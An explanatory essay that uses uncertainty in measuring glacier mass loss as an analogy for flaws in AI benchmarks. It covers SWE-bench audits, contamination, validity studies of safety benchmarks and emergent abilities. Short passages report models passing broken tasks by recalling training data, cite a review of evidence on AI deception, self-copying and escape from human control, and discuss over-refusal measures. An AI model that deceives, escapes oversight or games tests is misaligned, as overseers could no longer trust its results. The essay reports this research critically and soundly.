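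*Gravimetry* measures changes in mass, so it doesn't require an assumed density. Two satellites follow each other in the same orbit, and small changes in the distance between them show where the Earth's gravity has changed. But groundwater, rivers and slow movements of rock also affect gravity, so researchers use models to subtract their effects. The satellites cannot resolve anything smaller than a few hundred kilometres.

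| Method | What it records | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes and snow pits | Gain and loss at points on the surface | The points represent the whole glacier, and little melts inside or beneath it |
| Elevation models | Change in height over the surface | The density is right, and ice flow doesn't change the total |
| Altimetry | Change in height along tracks | The density is right, and the tracks represent the ice between them |
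| Gravimetry | Change in mass over hundreds of kilometres | Models correctly remove the effects of water and rock |

Glaciologists call stake readings the "direct" method, although most of the glacier has no stakes. Gravimetry arguably measures mass more directly, but it is useless for small glaciers. The GlaMBIE Team found the gravimetry results for Central Europe and six other regions with little ice too implausible to include.

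Fischer compared stakes with elevation models on six Austrian glaciers over 19 periods between 1953 and 2006. The two methods gave similar averages, −0.4 and −0.5 metres of water equivalent (m w.e.) a year, but over individual periods the accumulated difference ranged from −7.3 to +5.6 m w.e. Some of the difference came from errors in the maps, which ranged from 2 m w.e. for maps made from photographs to 0.02 m w.e. for maps made with airborne lasers. Melting at the base, seasonal snow and changes in the density of the surface layer contributed up to 0.7 m w.e. over ten years.

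How such errors add up depends on whether they are random or constant. If stake readings are wrong at random by 0.2 m w.e. a year, the errors partly cancel, and the total after 25 years is typically off by about 1 m w.e. If the readings are always 0.2 m w.e. too high, the total is off by 5 m w.e. A long record therefore makes a constant bias easier to find, but only if there is a second instrument to compare it with.

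### Fronts, areas and snow lines

All four methods take effort, and people have long recorded simpler things, such as the position of a glacier's front, its area on a satellite image, or the height of the snow line at the end of summer. The snow line shows roughly where the year's gains and losses cancel.

A hot summer removes mass from a glacier at once, but the glacier's front moves only as the ice adjusts over the following years or decades. Huss, Hock and colleagues report in *Conventional versus reference-surface mass balance* that many Alpine glaciers advanced briefly in the 1980s because they had gained mass for several years at the end of the 1970s. By the middle of the 1980s, their yearly mass balances had turned strongly negative.

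Area can be misleading even over several decades. Huss and colleagues studied 36 Swiss glaciers, including these three. The area losses are measured from the first detailed map, made in the 1930s or 1940s, to the last, made in the 2000s.

| Glacier | Area lost | Average balance, 1926–2008 (m w.e. a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Allalin | 6% | −0.17 |
| Gorner | 6% | −0.51 |
| Chessjen | 47% | −0.50 |

Gorner and Allalin lost the same share of their area, but Gorner lost mass three times as fast per square metre. Chessjen lost mass at about the same rate as Gorner, but it also lost nearly half its area. Gorner is large, with a thick, gently sloping tongue that can thin a great deal before its outline changes much, while Chessjen covers less than half a square kilometre. Allalin lost the least mass per square metre of all 36 glaciers, even though its front is almost 700 m higher up the mountain than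 it was 80 years earlier.

The snow line responds within a year, so it avoids the lag, but it doesn't show how much ice melts below it. Two glaciers with the same snow line can have very different balances if one has a long tongue in a warm valley or rock covering its lower part.

Rock is a particular problem in the Himalaya, where a lot of it falls onto the ice. A layer up to about a centimetre thick darkens the surface and speeds up melting, but a thicker layer insulates the ice and slows melting. The layer gets thicker towards the front, so a glacier can melt slowly at its front and faster higher up.

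Scherler, Bookhagen and Strecker (2011), in *Spatially variable response of Himalayan glaciers to climate change*, measured how glacier fronts had moved. Banerjee and Shankar, in *On the response of Himalayan glaciers to climate change*, sorted 189 of these glaciers by debris cover. Of the 61 with debris on less than a tenth of their surface, 82% were retreating, compared with 52% of the 128 with more debris. Judged by their fronts, nearly half of the debris-covered glaciers were stable or growing, even though the two kinds of glacier lie in the same regions and must have had similar climates.

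Banerjee and Shankar used a computer model of ice flowing down a slope to look for an explanation. They simulated about 1,000 glaciers, let them reach a steady state, and then moved the snow line up or down by 50 m. When it rose, bare glaciers began to retreat almost immediately. Debris-covered glaciers thinned while their fronts hardly moved, in some cases for more than a century, and they developed long, slow-moving tongues. No such tongues formed when the snow line fell.

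Many of the real glaciers with stationary fronts also had nearly motionless tongues, so Banerjee and Shankar counted these as shrinking. That raised the share of shrinking glaciers among those with extensive debris from 52% to 73%, much closer to the 82% for the others. The new figure depends on their model, not on measurements of how much each stagnant glacier had thinned, and they checked the model against the front of one real glacier, Dokriani in India. Satellite results are at least consistent with the new figure. The GlaMBIE Team put the average loss in the eastern part of South Asia at 0.52 m w.e. a year from 2000 to 2023, though this average includes glaciers with and without extensive debris.

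### Ice below the waterline

Elevation models can detect thinning behind a stationary front, but where a glacier ends in a lake, they miss the ice lost below the waterline. If an ice front 130 m thick rests on the lake bed, 30 m of it might be above the water and 100 m below. When the front retreats, the lake fills the space. The first elevation model shows the top of the ice and the second shows the lake surface, 30 m lower, so the satellite measures 30 m of a 130 m loss, or 23%. A more accurate satellite or an average of a hundred images would give the same 30 m.

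Gravimetry wouldn't help, even if it could resolve a single lake. At 0.9 tonnes per cubic metre, each square metre of the front held 117 tonnes of ice. Now 100 tonnes of water have replaced it, so the mass at that spot has fallen by only 17 tonnes.

Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Underestimated mass loss from lake-terminating glaciers in the greater Himalaya*, estimated the hidden loss from the lakes instead. They measured the lakes' areas on satellite images and used a known statistical relation between area and volume to estimate that 2.7 ± 0.8 Gt of water had replaced ice between 2000 and 2020. Earlier estimates had therefore understated the total loss from the region's lake-ending glaciers by 6.5 ± 2.1%. The error is much smaller than in the invented example because most of a glacier's loss happens above the waterline, where elevation models can measure it.

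The underestimate varies widely around the average. In the central Himalaya, where the lakes grew fastest, it was 10 ± 4%. The University of St Andrews' *New study reveals ‘invisible’ glacier loss in the greater Himalaya* gives 65% for Galong Co, so a water manager there who applied the regional correction would still greatly underestimate the loss. The correction is also uncertain because the lakes' depths are mostly inferred. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the lakes grew by 33 ± 2% in area and 42 ± 14% in volume.

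### Greenland's missing ice

A similar omission in Greenland involves far more ice, lost as glacier fronts retreated. *Ubiquitous acceleration in Greenland Ice Sheet calving from 1985 to 2022* (Greene, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) combined 236,328 observations of where glaciers ended, some traced by people and some by AI programs, into monthly maps of the ice sheet's extent over those years. The retreat removed 5,091 ± 72 square kilometres of the ice sheet, or 1,034 ± 120 Gt of ice. Accepted estimates had left this out and so understated Greenland's recent loss by as much as 20%.

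*NASA Study* (2024), the announcement from NASA JPL, where Greene works, compares the 1,034 Gt with an earlier estimate of 4,890 Gt and gives the difference as 21%. The first figure covers 1985–2022 and the second 1992–2020, so the percentage is approximate. The first few years probably matter little because the ice sheet's extent was fairly steady until 2000.

According to the earth-science magazine Eos, the earlier estimate drew on altimetry, gravimetry and "flux gates", which are lines across a glacier where researchers calculate how much ice flows past. These methods use different physics, but they all relied on the assumption that the amount of calving was steady, and they could miss changes at the ice sheet's edges or in narrow fjords. Their agreement was good evidence against an error specific to one method, but it couldn't reveal something they all left out.

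How much the omission matters depends on what the figure is used for. An error of up to 20% is serious in a record of Greenland's ice. But the missing ice had almost no direct effect on sea level, because most of it lay below sea level in fjords and seawater has taken its place. Retreat also raises sea level by letting ice further inland flow to the sea faster, but scientists had already measured that rise, and Greene told Eos that "the old numbers are still the correct ones."

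Part of the Atlantic's circulation depends on cold, salty water sinking in the north, and melted ice makes the water less salty. Greene and colleagues consider the extra loss large enough to affect this circulation, so ocean models should include the missing ice. Derrick Lampkin, a scientist outside the study, told Eos that it is still unclear how much fresh water it would take to affect the circulation, so nobody can yet say how much difference the missing ice will make.

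The GlaMBIE Team excluded front retreat because they wanted to measure the contribution to sea level. They cite an estimate of 10 ± 3 Gt a year for retreat among Northern Hemisphere glaciers, compared with their own worldwide total of 273 Gt a year. The choice is sensible, but it can cause problems when someone compares the result with a figure based on another definition. For example, observed losses on the Antarctic and subantarctic islands are well below what glacier models project, and the GlaMBIE Team suggest that this may be partly because the projections include ice below sea level.

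### When a moving front is useful

Front position is a poor guide to the mass of a debris-covered Himalayan glacier, but Greene and colleagues found it useful in Greenland. The ice there reaches its greatest extent in May and its smallest between September and October, losing an average of 193 ± 25 square kilometres in between. The seasonal movement of a glacier's front correlated strongly with its retreat over the decades. Jakobshavn Isbræ, on the west coast, had the largest seasonal movement and ranked second in mass loss.

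A plausible reason for the link is that a glacier that responds strongly to one warm summer is likely to respond strongly to a warming climate too. Eos reports a seasonal cycle in 88% of the glaciers that end in the sea and in none of those that end on land, which fits the idea that the ocean drives much of the change. A few years of satellite images might therefore show which glaciers are vulnerable, long before decades of retreat do.

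The indicator comes from comparing many glaciers over one period, so it may fail for a kind of change that those glaciers did not experience. Lampkin warns against using seasonal changes for long-term predictions and against assuming the approach works in Antarctica. *Atlantic water intrusion triggers rapid retreat and regime change* describes a Greenland glacier called Steenstrup, whose average front position in 2015 was only about 200 m from its 1985 position. In most years the front hardly moved with the seasons, so the indicator would have suggested a low risk. Then Atlantic water reached the glacier, and the glacier retreated rapidly after 2018.

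### The average of a shrinking glacier

Averages can also mislead when the thing being averaged changes. Glaciologists usually divide each year's gain or loss by the area the glacier covers that year, and they call the result the *conventional* balance. Suppose a glacier has four zones of equal area whose yearly balances, from top to bottom, are +1, 0, −1 and −4 m w.e. The average is −1. If the lowest zone melts away while the climate and the other three zones stay the same, the average rises to 0, and the glacier looks healthier because it has lost its worst part.

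The *reference-surface* balance removes this effect. It is the balance the glacier would have if it had kept its shape from a chosen date, so in the example it stays at −1. Huss and colleagues calculated both balances for their 36 Swiss glaciers from 1926 to 2008, using a model tuned to repeated elevation maps and more than 10,000 measurements on the ice. The conventional balance averaged −0.36 m w.e. a year and the reference-surface balance averaged −0.45. The gap grew from zero at the start to 0.14 m w.e. a year in the last decade.

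The gap would have grown further, but as a glacier thins, its surface also sinks into warmer air and melts faster. On average, this cancelled about half of the apparent improvement from losing the lowest ice.

The conventional balance is still reliable for comparing one year with the next, although it understates the long-term trend. Its year-to-year variation had a standard deviation of 0.65 m w.e., almost identical to the 0.66 m w.e. of the reference-surface balance. A hydrologist who needs to know how much water a glacier will release should use the conventional balance, because only existing ice can melt. Someone studying the climate needs the reference-surface balance, but nobody can check it with stakes because the old surface is gone.

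Huss and colleagues advise against expressing the gap as a percentage. In most years between 2000 and 2008, the gap was 10–20% of the reference-surface balance. In the very hot summer of 2003 it was only 5%, because the loss that year was much larger while the gap hardly changed.

### Combining 233 estimates

The GlaMBIE Team had to combine all these methods. They collected 233 regional estimates from 35 research teams, covering the world's glaciers outside the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, and converted them to the same units, years and areas. They then separated each series into a long-term average and each year's departure from it:

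departure in year y = balance in year y − average balance over a shared period.

Stakes give good measurements of how each year departs from the average, because a warm summer affects glaciers in much the same way across several hundred kilometres. They are a poor guide to the average itself, since only about 500 glaciers, less than 1% of the world's total, have stake measurements, and these are not typical. The bias in the long-term trend ranged from −0.61 m w.e. a year in the tropics to +0.53 in New Zealand. Elevation models cover nearly all glaciers but give little information about single years. So the GlaMBIE Team took the departures from the stakes and the averages from the elevation models.

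Suppose stakes in a region show balances of −1.5, −0.5 and −1.0 over three years. The average is −1.0, so the departures from it are −0.5, +0.5 and 0. If elevation models give an average of −0.6 for the whole region, adding the departures to that average gives a combined series of −1.1, −0.1 and −0.6. The combined series takes its year-to-year variation from the stakes and its average from the elevation models.

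The GlaMBIE Team averaged this series with those from altimetry and gravimetry, wherever the experts had enough confidence in them. They concluded that glaciers lost 273 ± 16 Gt a year from 2000 to 2023, and that the rate was 36 ± 10% higher in the second half than in the first. In the regions with the most ice, stakes alone would have given a loss 25% higher than the combined estimate, elevation models alone 5% higher, gravimetry alone 1% higher, and altimetry alone 9% lower.

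This procedure relies on judgement. The experts decided in a workshop which results to trust, and one reason they rejected some was that the results looked implausible. Rejecting results for that reason can favour those the experts already expect, although gravimetry's coarse resolution is a good independent reason to distrust it for small glaciers. The GlaMBIE Team also acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow. Many of the estimates use the same satellites or similar methods and are likely to share errors, so the 233 estimates contain much less information than 233 independent ones would.

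Altimetry gives a smaller loss than elevation models, on average by 0.08 ± 0.08 m w.e. a year, and this disagreement remains unexplained. The yearly difference is small, but it usually goes the same way, so it accumulates. Weighted by area, it reaches 2.27 ± 0.33 m w.e. over the whole period, or about 1,602 Gt. That is about a quarter of the estimated total loss of 6,542 ± 387 Gt, and four times that estimate's stated margin of error. The gap doesn't affect the conclusion that glaciers are shrinking, but it matters when accounting for sea-level rise because it is equivalent to 4.4 mm of the glaciers' contribution of about 18 mm.

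Guyez, Berthier and colleagues (2026), in *Glacier elevation change estimates*, are studying Iceland's ice caps to find the cause of the gap, using airborne laser surveys as a more accurate check. Their preliminary results show the same gap on individual ice caps and glaciers, so it probably doesn't come only from combining results into regional figures. An earlier comparison that the GlaMBIE Team cite found the gap at all heights on the ice, which is evidence against patchy coverage being the only cause. Guyez and colleagues have not yet compared the methods over exactly the same period or tested the effect of different software.

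Averaging the two methods doesn't solve the problem. If the elevation models are right, an equal average is wrong by half the gap. Gravimetry doesn't settle the question either. It differs from elevation models by only 0.02 m w.e. a year on average, but that average includes differences of +0.24 in Alaska and −0.22 in the Southern Andes, which nearly cancel.

### From ice to AI models

A chatbot's average satisfaction rating will rise if its unhappiest users leave, just as a glacier's average balance improves when its lowest ice has gone. To avoid this, a developer could follow a fixed group of users, including those who stop using the product. Three coding benchmarks that all rely on automatic tests may agree closely and still share an omission, as the methods used in Greenland did. Developers therefore have reason to combine measures that fail in different ways, such as tests and maintainers'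 reviews.

Glaciologists have two advantages that AI evaluators lack. All their methods eventually produce a mass, so they can say that one result is 0.08 m w.e. a year below another, whereas ten points on a reasoning benchmark and ten points on a coding benchmark have no common unit. Glaciologists can also compare their estimates with the measured rise in sea level, because ice that leaves a glacier must go somewhere, while AI evaluators have no such total for a model's abilities.

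Measuring a glacier also doesn't change how it melts. Developers, however, can train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark, which can raise its score without a matching improvement elsewhere. An elevation model will miss the ice below a lake for the same reason in twenty years as it does today, so researchers will be able to use the same correction, but a correction for a benchmark may stop working after the next round of training.

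## Reviews and audits of AI benchmarks

Researchers can check an AI benchmark by comparing its scores with other measurements. They can also inspect the benchmark itself, by reading how it was designed and checking its tasks one at a time. Researchers have found many faults through such inspections, but it is usually harder to find out how much a fault affects the conclusions people draw from a score.

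### How authors define and defend their benchmarks

To find their 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then discarded those that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They answered the same questions about each benchmark, such as where its tasks came from and what evidence the paper gave that it measured what it was meant to.

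About a fifth of the papers did not define what their benchmark measured. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition; such definitions are common for ideas like "harmlessness". Authors reused data from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of cases, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer someone's question. Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

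Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so another model may score 83% only because of which questions were chosen. Uncertainty estimates matter more as models' scores get closer together. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer separated the best models well.

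The shares in the review are approximate. When two specialists coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be useful without meeting all of the reviewers' recommendations. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although its authors did no error analysis and models have probably seen some of the questions in training. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

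Scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, may depend on the judgement of a person or another model. *Measurement Without Validity* surveys 55 papers on evaluating agents and finds that 26 did not report agreement between judges corrected for chance. If two judges each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82%, so high agreement can mean little without this correction. The survey deliberately covers papers with particular kinds of problem, so its figures can't be applied to the whole field.

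### Safety benchmarks as proxies of proxies

A safety benchmark has to represent harm that usually hasn't happened yet. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They found that 81% tested only for known risks, and 68% used single exchanges rather than longer conversations. For 79%, the main or only result was a proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity levels.

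Yu and colleagues describe the resulting scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Benchmark developers first represent an abstract idea, such as safety, with a set of prompts, then reduce the model's replies to a number, such as the share of prompts it refuses. Both steps can go wrong. The prompts might ask bluntly about self-harm, for example, while people in distress tend to hint at it. A grader that looks for the words of a refusal might also give credit to a reply that apologises and then provides the dangerous information. Even if the idea correlates fairly strongly with the proxy used in the first step, and that proxy with the score, the score can be barely related to the idea.

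Yu and colleagues suggest a partial correction that takes account of how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

The paper applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those asking for sexual content. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, these categories made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries. The formula therefore gives about 1.1 unrefused queries per 100,000 for self-harm and 9 per 1,000 for sexual content, more than 800 times as many. The paper reports 1.2 per 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts. It also leaves out severity, although one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than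 many sexual stories.

There is little evidence against which to calibrate evaluations of the most extreme risks. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make an AI system hard for its developers to predict or steer, such as deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated each study, and none of the studies reached a high standard of external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the same result outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the outcome. They add that researchers may never be able to obtain better evidence responsibly for some properties, since a realistic test of whether a model can spread beyond human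 control would itself be dangerous.

Public benchmarks poorly cover the capabilities that concern European regulators. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions with those capabilities. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication.

### Audits of broken tasks

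In a 2024 audit, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers to a problem, and selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

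In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the programmer must make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it uses another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

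The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a model had trouble solving, and a faulty test can make a problem hard to solve. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500. If none of them could be solved, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best result at the time, 80.9%.

But OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the task description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release in which the software's developers had added it. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs that the problems had appeared in their training data, and found such signs in all three. Gemini reproduced one solution exactly from the task's ID. The score therefore contains one error that lowers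 it and another that raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out for any particular model.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, with five engineers assigned to each task, the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Neither group examined the unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

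The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of these had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. On other tasks, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description left out.

New problems written by paid experts can still contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, whose problems typically take a specialist hours to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study that found flawed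 tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

### Do tests with the same label agree?

A benchmark may measure something other than what it is named for, even if every task is sound. Researchers can check for this by comparing benchmarks. Tests have *convergent validity* if they agree with other tests of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with tests of different things. Cronbach and Meehl's imagined anxiety test needed evidence of both.

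Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with the concept that its authors claimed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They then dropped four that hardly separated the models and four on which answer format had distorted the rankings. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which shows how similarly two benchmarks rank the models.

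Many pairs of safety benchmarks labelled as tests of the same thing, whether refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, had correlations near or below zero. A buyer who chooses the least biased model on one test may therefore get one of the most biased on another. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, because a concept can have several uncorrelated parts. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five signs that need not be correlated.

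Capability benchmarks agreed well with one another, but tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as strongly as with other tests of reasoning. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with the answers to individual questions. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once with a single ability score per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate score for each benchmark. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate scores for knowledge and reasoning improved the predictions by only 0.011. Separate scores for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) improved them by 0.062, so those two labels do describe different things.

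A benchmark's scoring format also affects which other benchmarks it agrees with. When Desai and colleagues took three scoring formats into account, sharing a format predicted agreement more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). When they compared only benchmarks that use a language model as judge with all the rest, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater agreement. Some of the agreement between two benchmarks scored by language models may therefore come from their judges' preferences.

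A benchmark's label can mislead, as with BBQ, a widely reported test of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests (difference in average correlation 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

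### Safety scores that follow capability

A 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, *Safetywashing*, had already raised this problem for safety benchmarks in general. According to Desai and colleagues, it found that model rankings on many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work, and claim that the model was safer because its scores had risen.

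The later results support this for some kinds of safety. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were exceptions. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, which wouldn't happen if general capability were raising both scores.

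Greater capability can also make a safety score worse. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, sex, race and education, and differences between groups lower the score. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger differences, which may be why scores on this benchmark tended to fall as scores on knowledge tests rose. A safety score that rises with capability can still be valid, because a model that interprets a request better may also handle it more safely. But a rise in such a score is poor evidence that safety work caused the improvement.

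### Separating capability from size

Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so scores on their capability tests may correlate mainly because larger models do better at everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined this using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and the highest was 0.93, between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of things in a list.

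Kearns first predicted each score from the model's size alone. If n is the number of parameters (the values that a model adjusts during training), the prediction is

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β))).

Here c is the score that guessing would give, β is the difficulty of the task, and α is how sharply scores rise with model size. On a task with two possible answers, c is 0.5, so a model with log n equal to β should score 75%. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is therefore partly why benchmarks agree, but much of the agreement remains among models of similar size.

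Kearns then built a model that treats size, capabilities and measurement error separately. In outline,

capability = weight × log n + the model's own departure

score = the capabilities that the task draws on + measurement error.

Two models of the same size can differ in capability, and an unusually good score can be partly luck. The usual statistical methods each leave out either model size or measurement error. Psychologists' factor analysis, which looks for hidden abilities behind a set of scores, does not account for size. When Kearns applied it to language models, the strongest "ability" it found was largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists' scaling laws include size but not measurement error.

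Kearns's model did better than factor analysis on two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, though it did slightly worse on several others. A more practical test was to hide one task at a time and use the lowest 80% of scores on it to predict the highest 20%. Kearns's model made more accurate predictions than the scaling-law method, which is useful for forecasting how stronger models will do on a new benchmark. But the hidden tasks were multiple-choice questions too, so the test can't show whether the estimated capabilities would predict anything outside a benchmark.

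### Rankings that survive bad scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that they can rank models correctly even when their scores are inaccurate. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 problems are impossible, and one model solves 70% of the other 400 while another solves 80%. They will score 56% and 64%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. The impossible problems narrow the gap between the models, but this doesn't matter to someone who only has to choose between them.

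Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The original benchmark had therefore apparently ranked the models more or less correctly despite its errors.

The defence works when errors affect all the models similarly. If the weaker model in the example has memorised the expected answers to 50 of the impossible problems, its score rises to 66% and it overtakes the better one. The testing procedure can also change rankings. Desai and colleagues compared some of their results with those of HELM, an earlier project that had tested three of the same models. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on the four that they later dropped, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not, which changed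 how models laid out their answers. Both figures are rough because they are based on only three models.

A *capability index*, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, relies on agreement of this kind. Kearns's argument for combining tests is that each has its own faults, which should average out across enough tests. The correlations that he and Desai and colleagues found among capability tests suggest that models do have an overall order. An index can also compare models over a longer period than any one benchmark, since new tests can replace old ones that have become too easy.

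If developers train their models on public questions from many benchmarks, the scores will rise together, and so will any index that combines them. An index depends on agreement among its tests, but when tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in nearly the same order, a high index value can't show that a model is strong in one and weak in the other. An index built from capability tests also doesn't help assess refusal or bias, on which benchmarks often disagree.

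### A flawed test can still predict well

An audit can show that a task is broken, but it can't show how well the total score predicts an outcome outside the benchmark, such as which model will save a firm the most time. A coding benchmark with unfair tests might predict that fairly well, while one with only clear tasks and correct answers might predict it badly because the firm's work differs from the tasks.

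An audit's findings also depend on which problems it selects. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because a model kept failing them, a method that finds overly strict tests but tends to miss overly lenient ones, because models pass those. METR's maintainers rejected much of the code that had already passed the tests. Repairing only the overly strict tests would raise scores and could leave them further from the share of code that maintainers would accept.

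Testing whether a benchmark predicts an outcome requires measuring that outcome for the same models. In medicine, developers often report scores on licensing-exam questions. Alaa and colleagues took a step toward such a test in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), where they checked popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and found significant gaps. Clinical records are closer to a doctor's work than exam questions are, but they don't show what happens when patients ask a chatbot their own questions.

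## Laboratory comparisons: the score stays still and the model changes

Researchers who can't follow patients or programmers can still check a benchmark score by measuring the same model outputs again with a rule that picks up smaller differences. This finer measure is usually a proxy too. But if it changes a lot while the score hardly moves, there is a change that the score doesn't reflect, and people can then ask whether it matters for their purpose.

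### Exact match and emergent abilities

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the answer to an arithmetic problem is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. Under exact matching, an answer with any wrong token scores zero, so the expected score is the per-token accuracy to the fifth power.

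| Per-token accuracy | Expected exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

Each row is a 20-point improvement on the one before. The first improvement adds about 3 points to the score and the last adds 42. A plot of such scores against model size will show a nearly flat line and then a steep rise, even if the models improve steadily.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests on today's models give no warning of them.

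Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered another explanation in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from the *loss*, a measure of prediction error that is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. Suppose the loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. Then, for a positive constant c and a negative constant α,

probability of a correct token = exp(−(N/c)^α)

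exact-match score on L tokens = (probability of a correct token)^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − probability of a correct token).

The exact-match score bends sharply when L is large, while the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the improvement in each token.

To test this, they had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored by exact match, which counts only fully correct answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

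Short tests made the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 25% should get about one in a thousand five-token answers right, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of scoring zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier annotator had listed appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain an ability suddenly as size increased, even though average error fell smoothly, by counting only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

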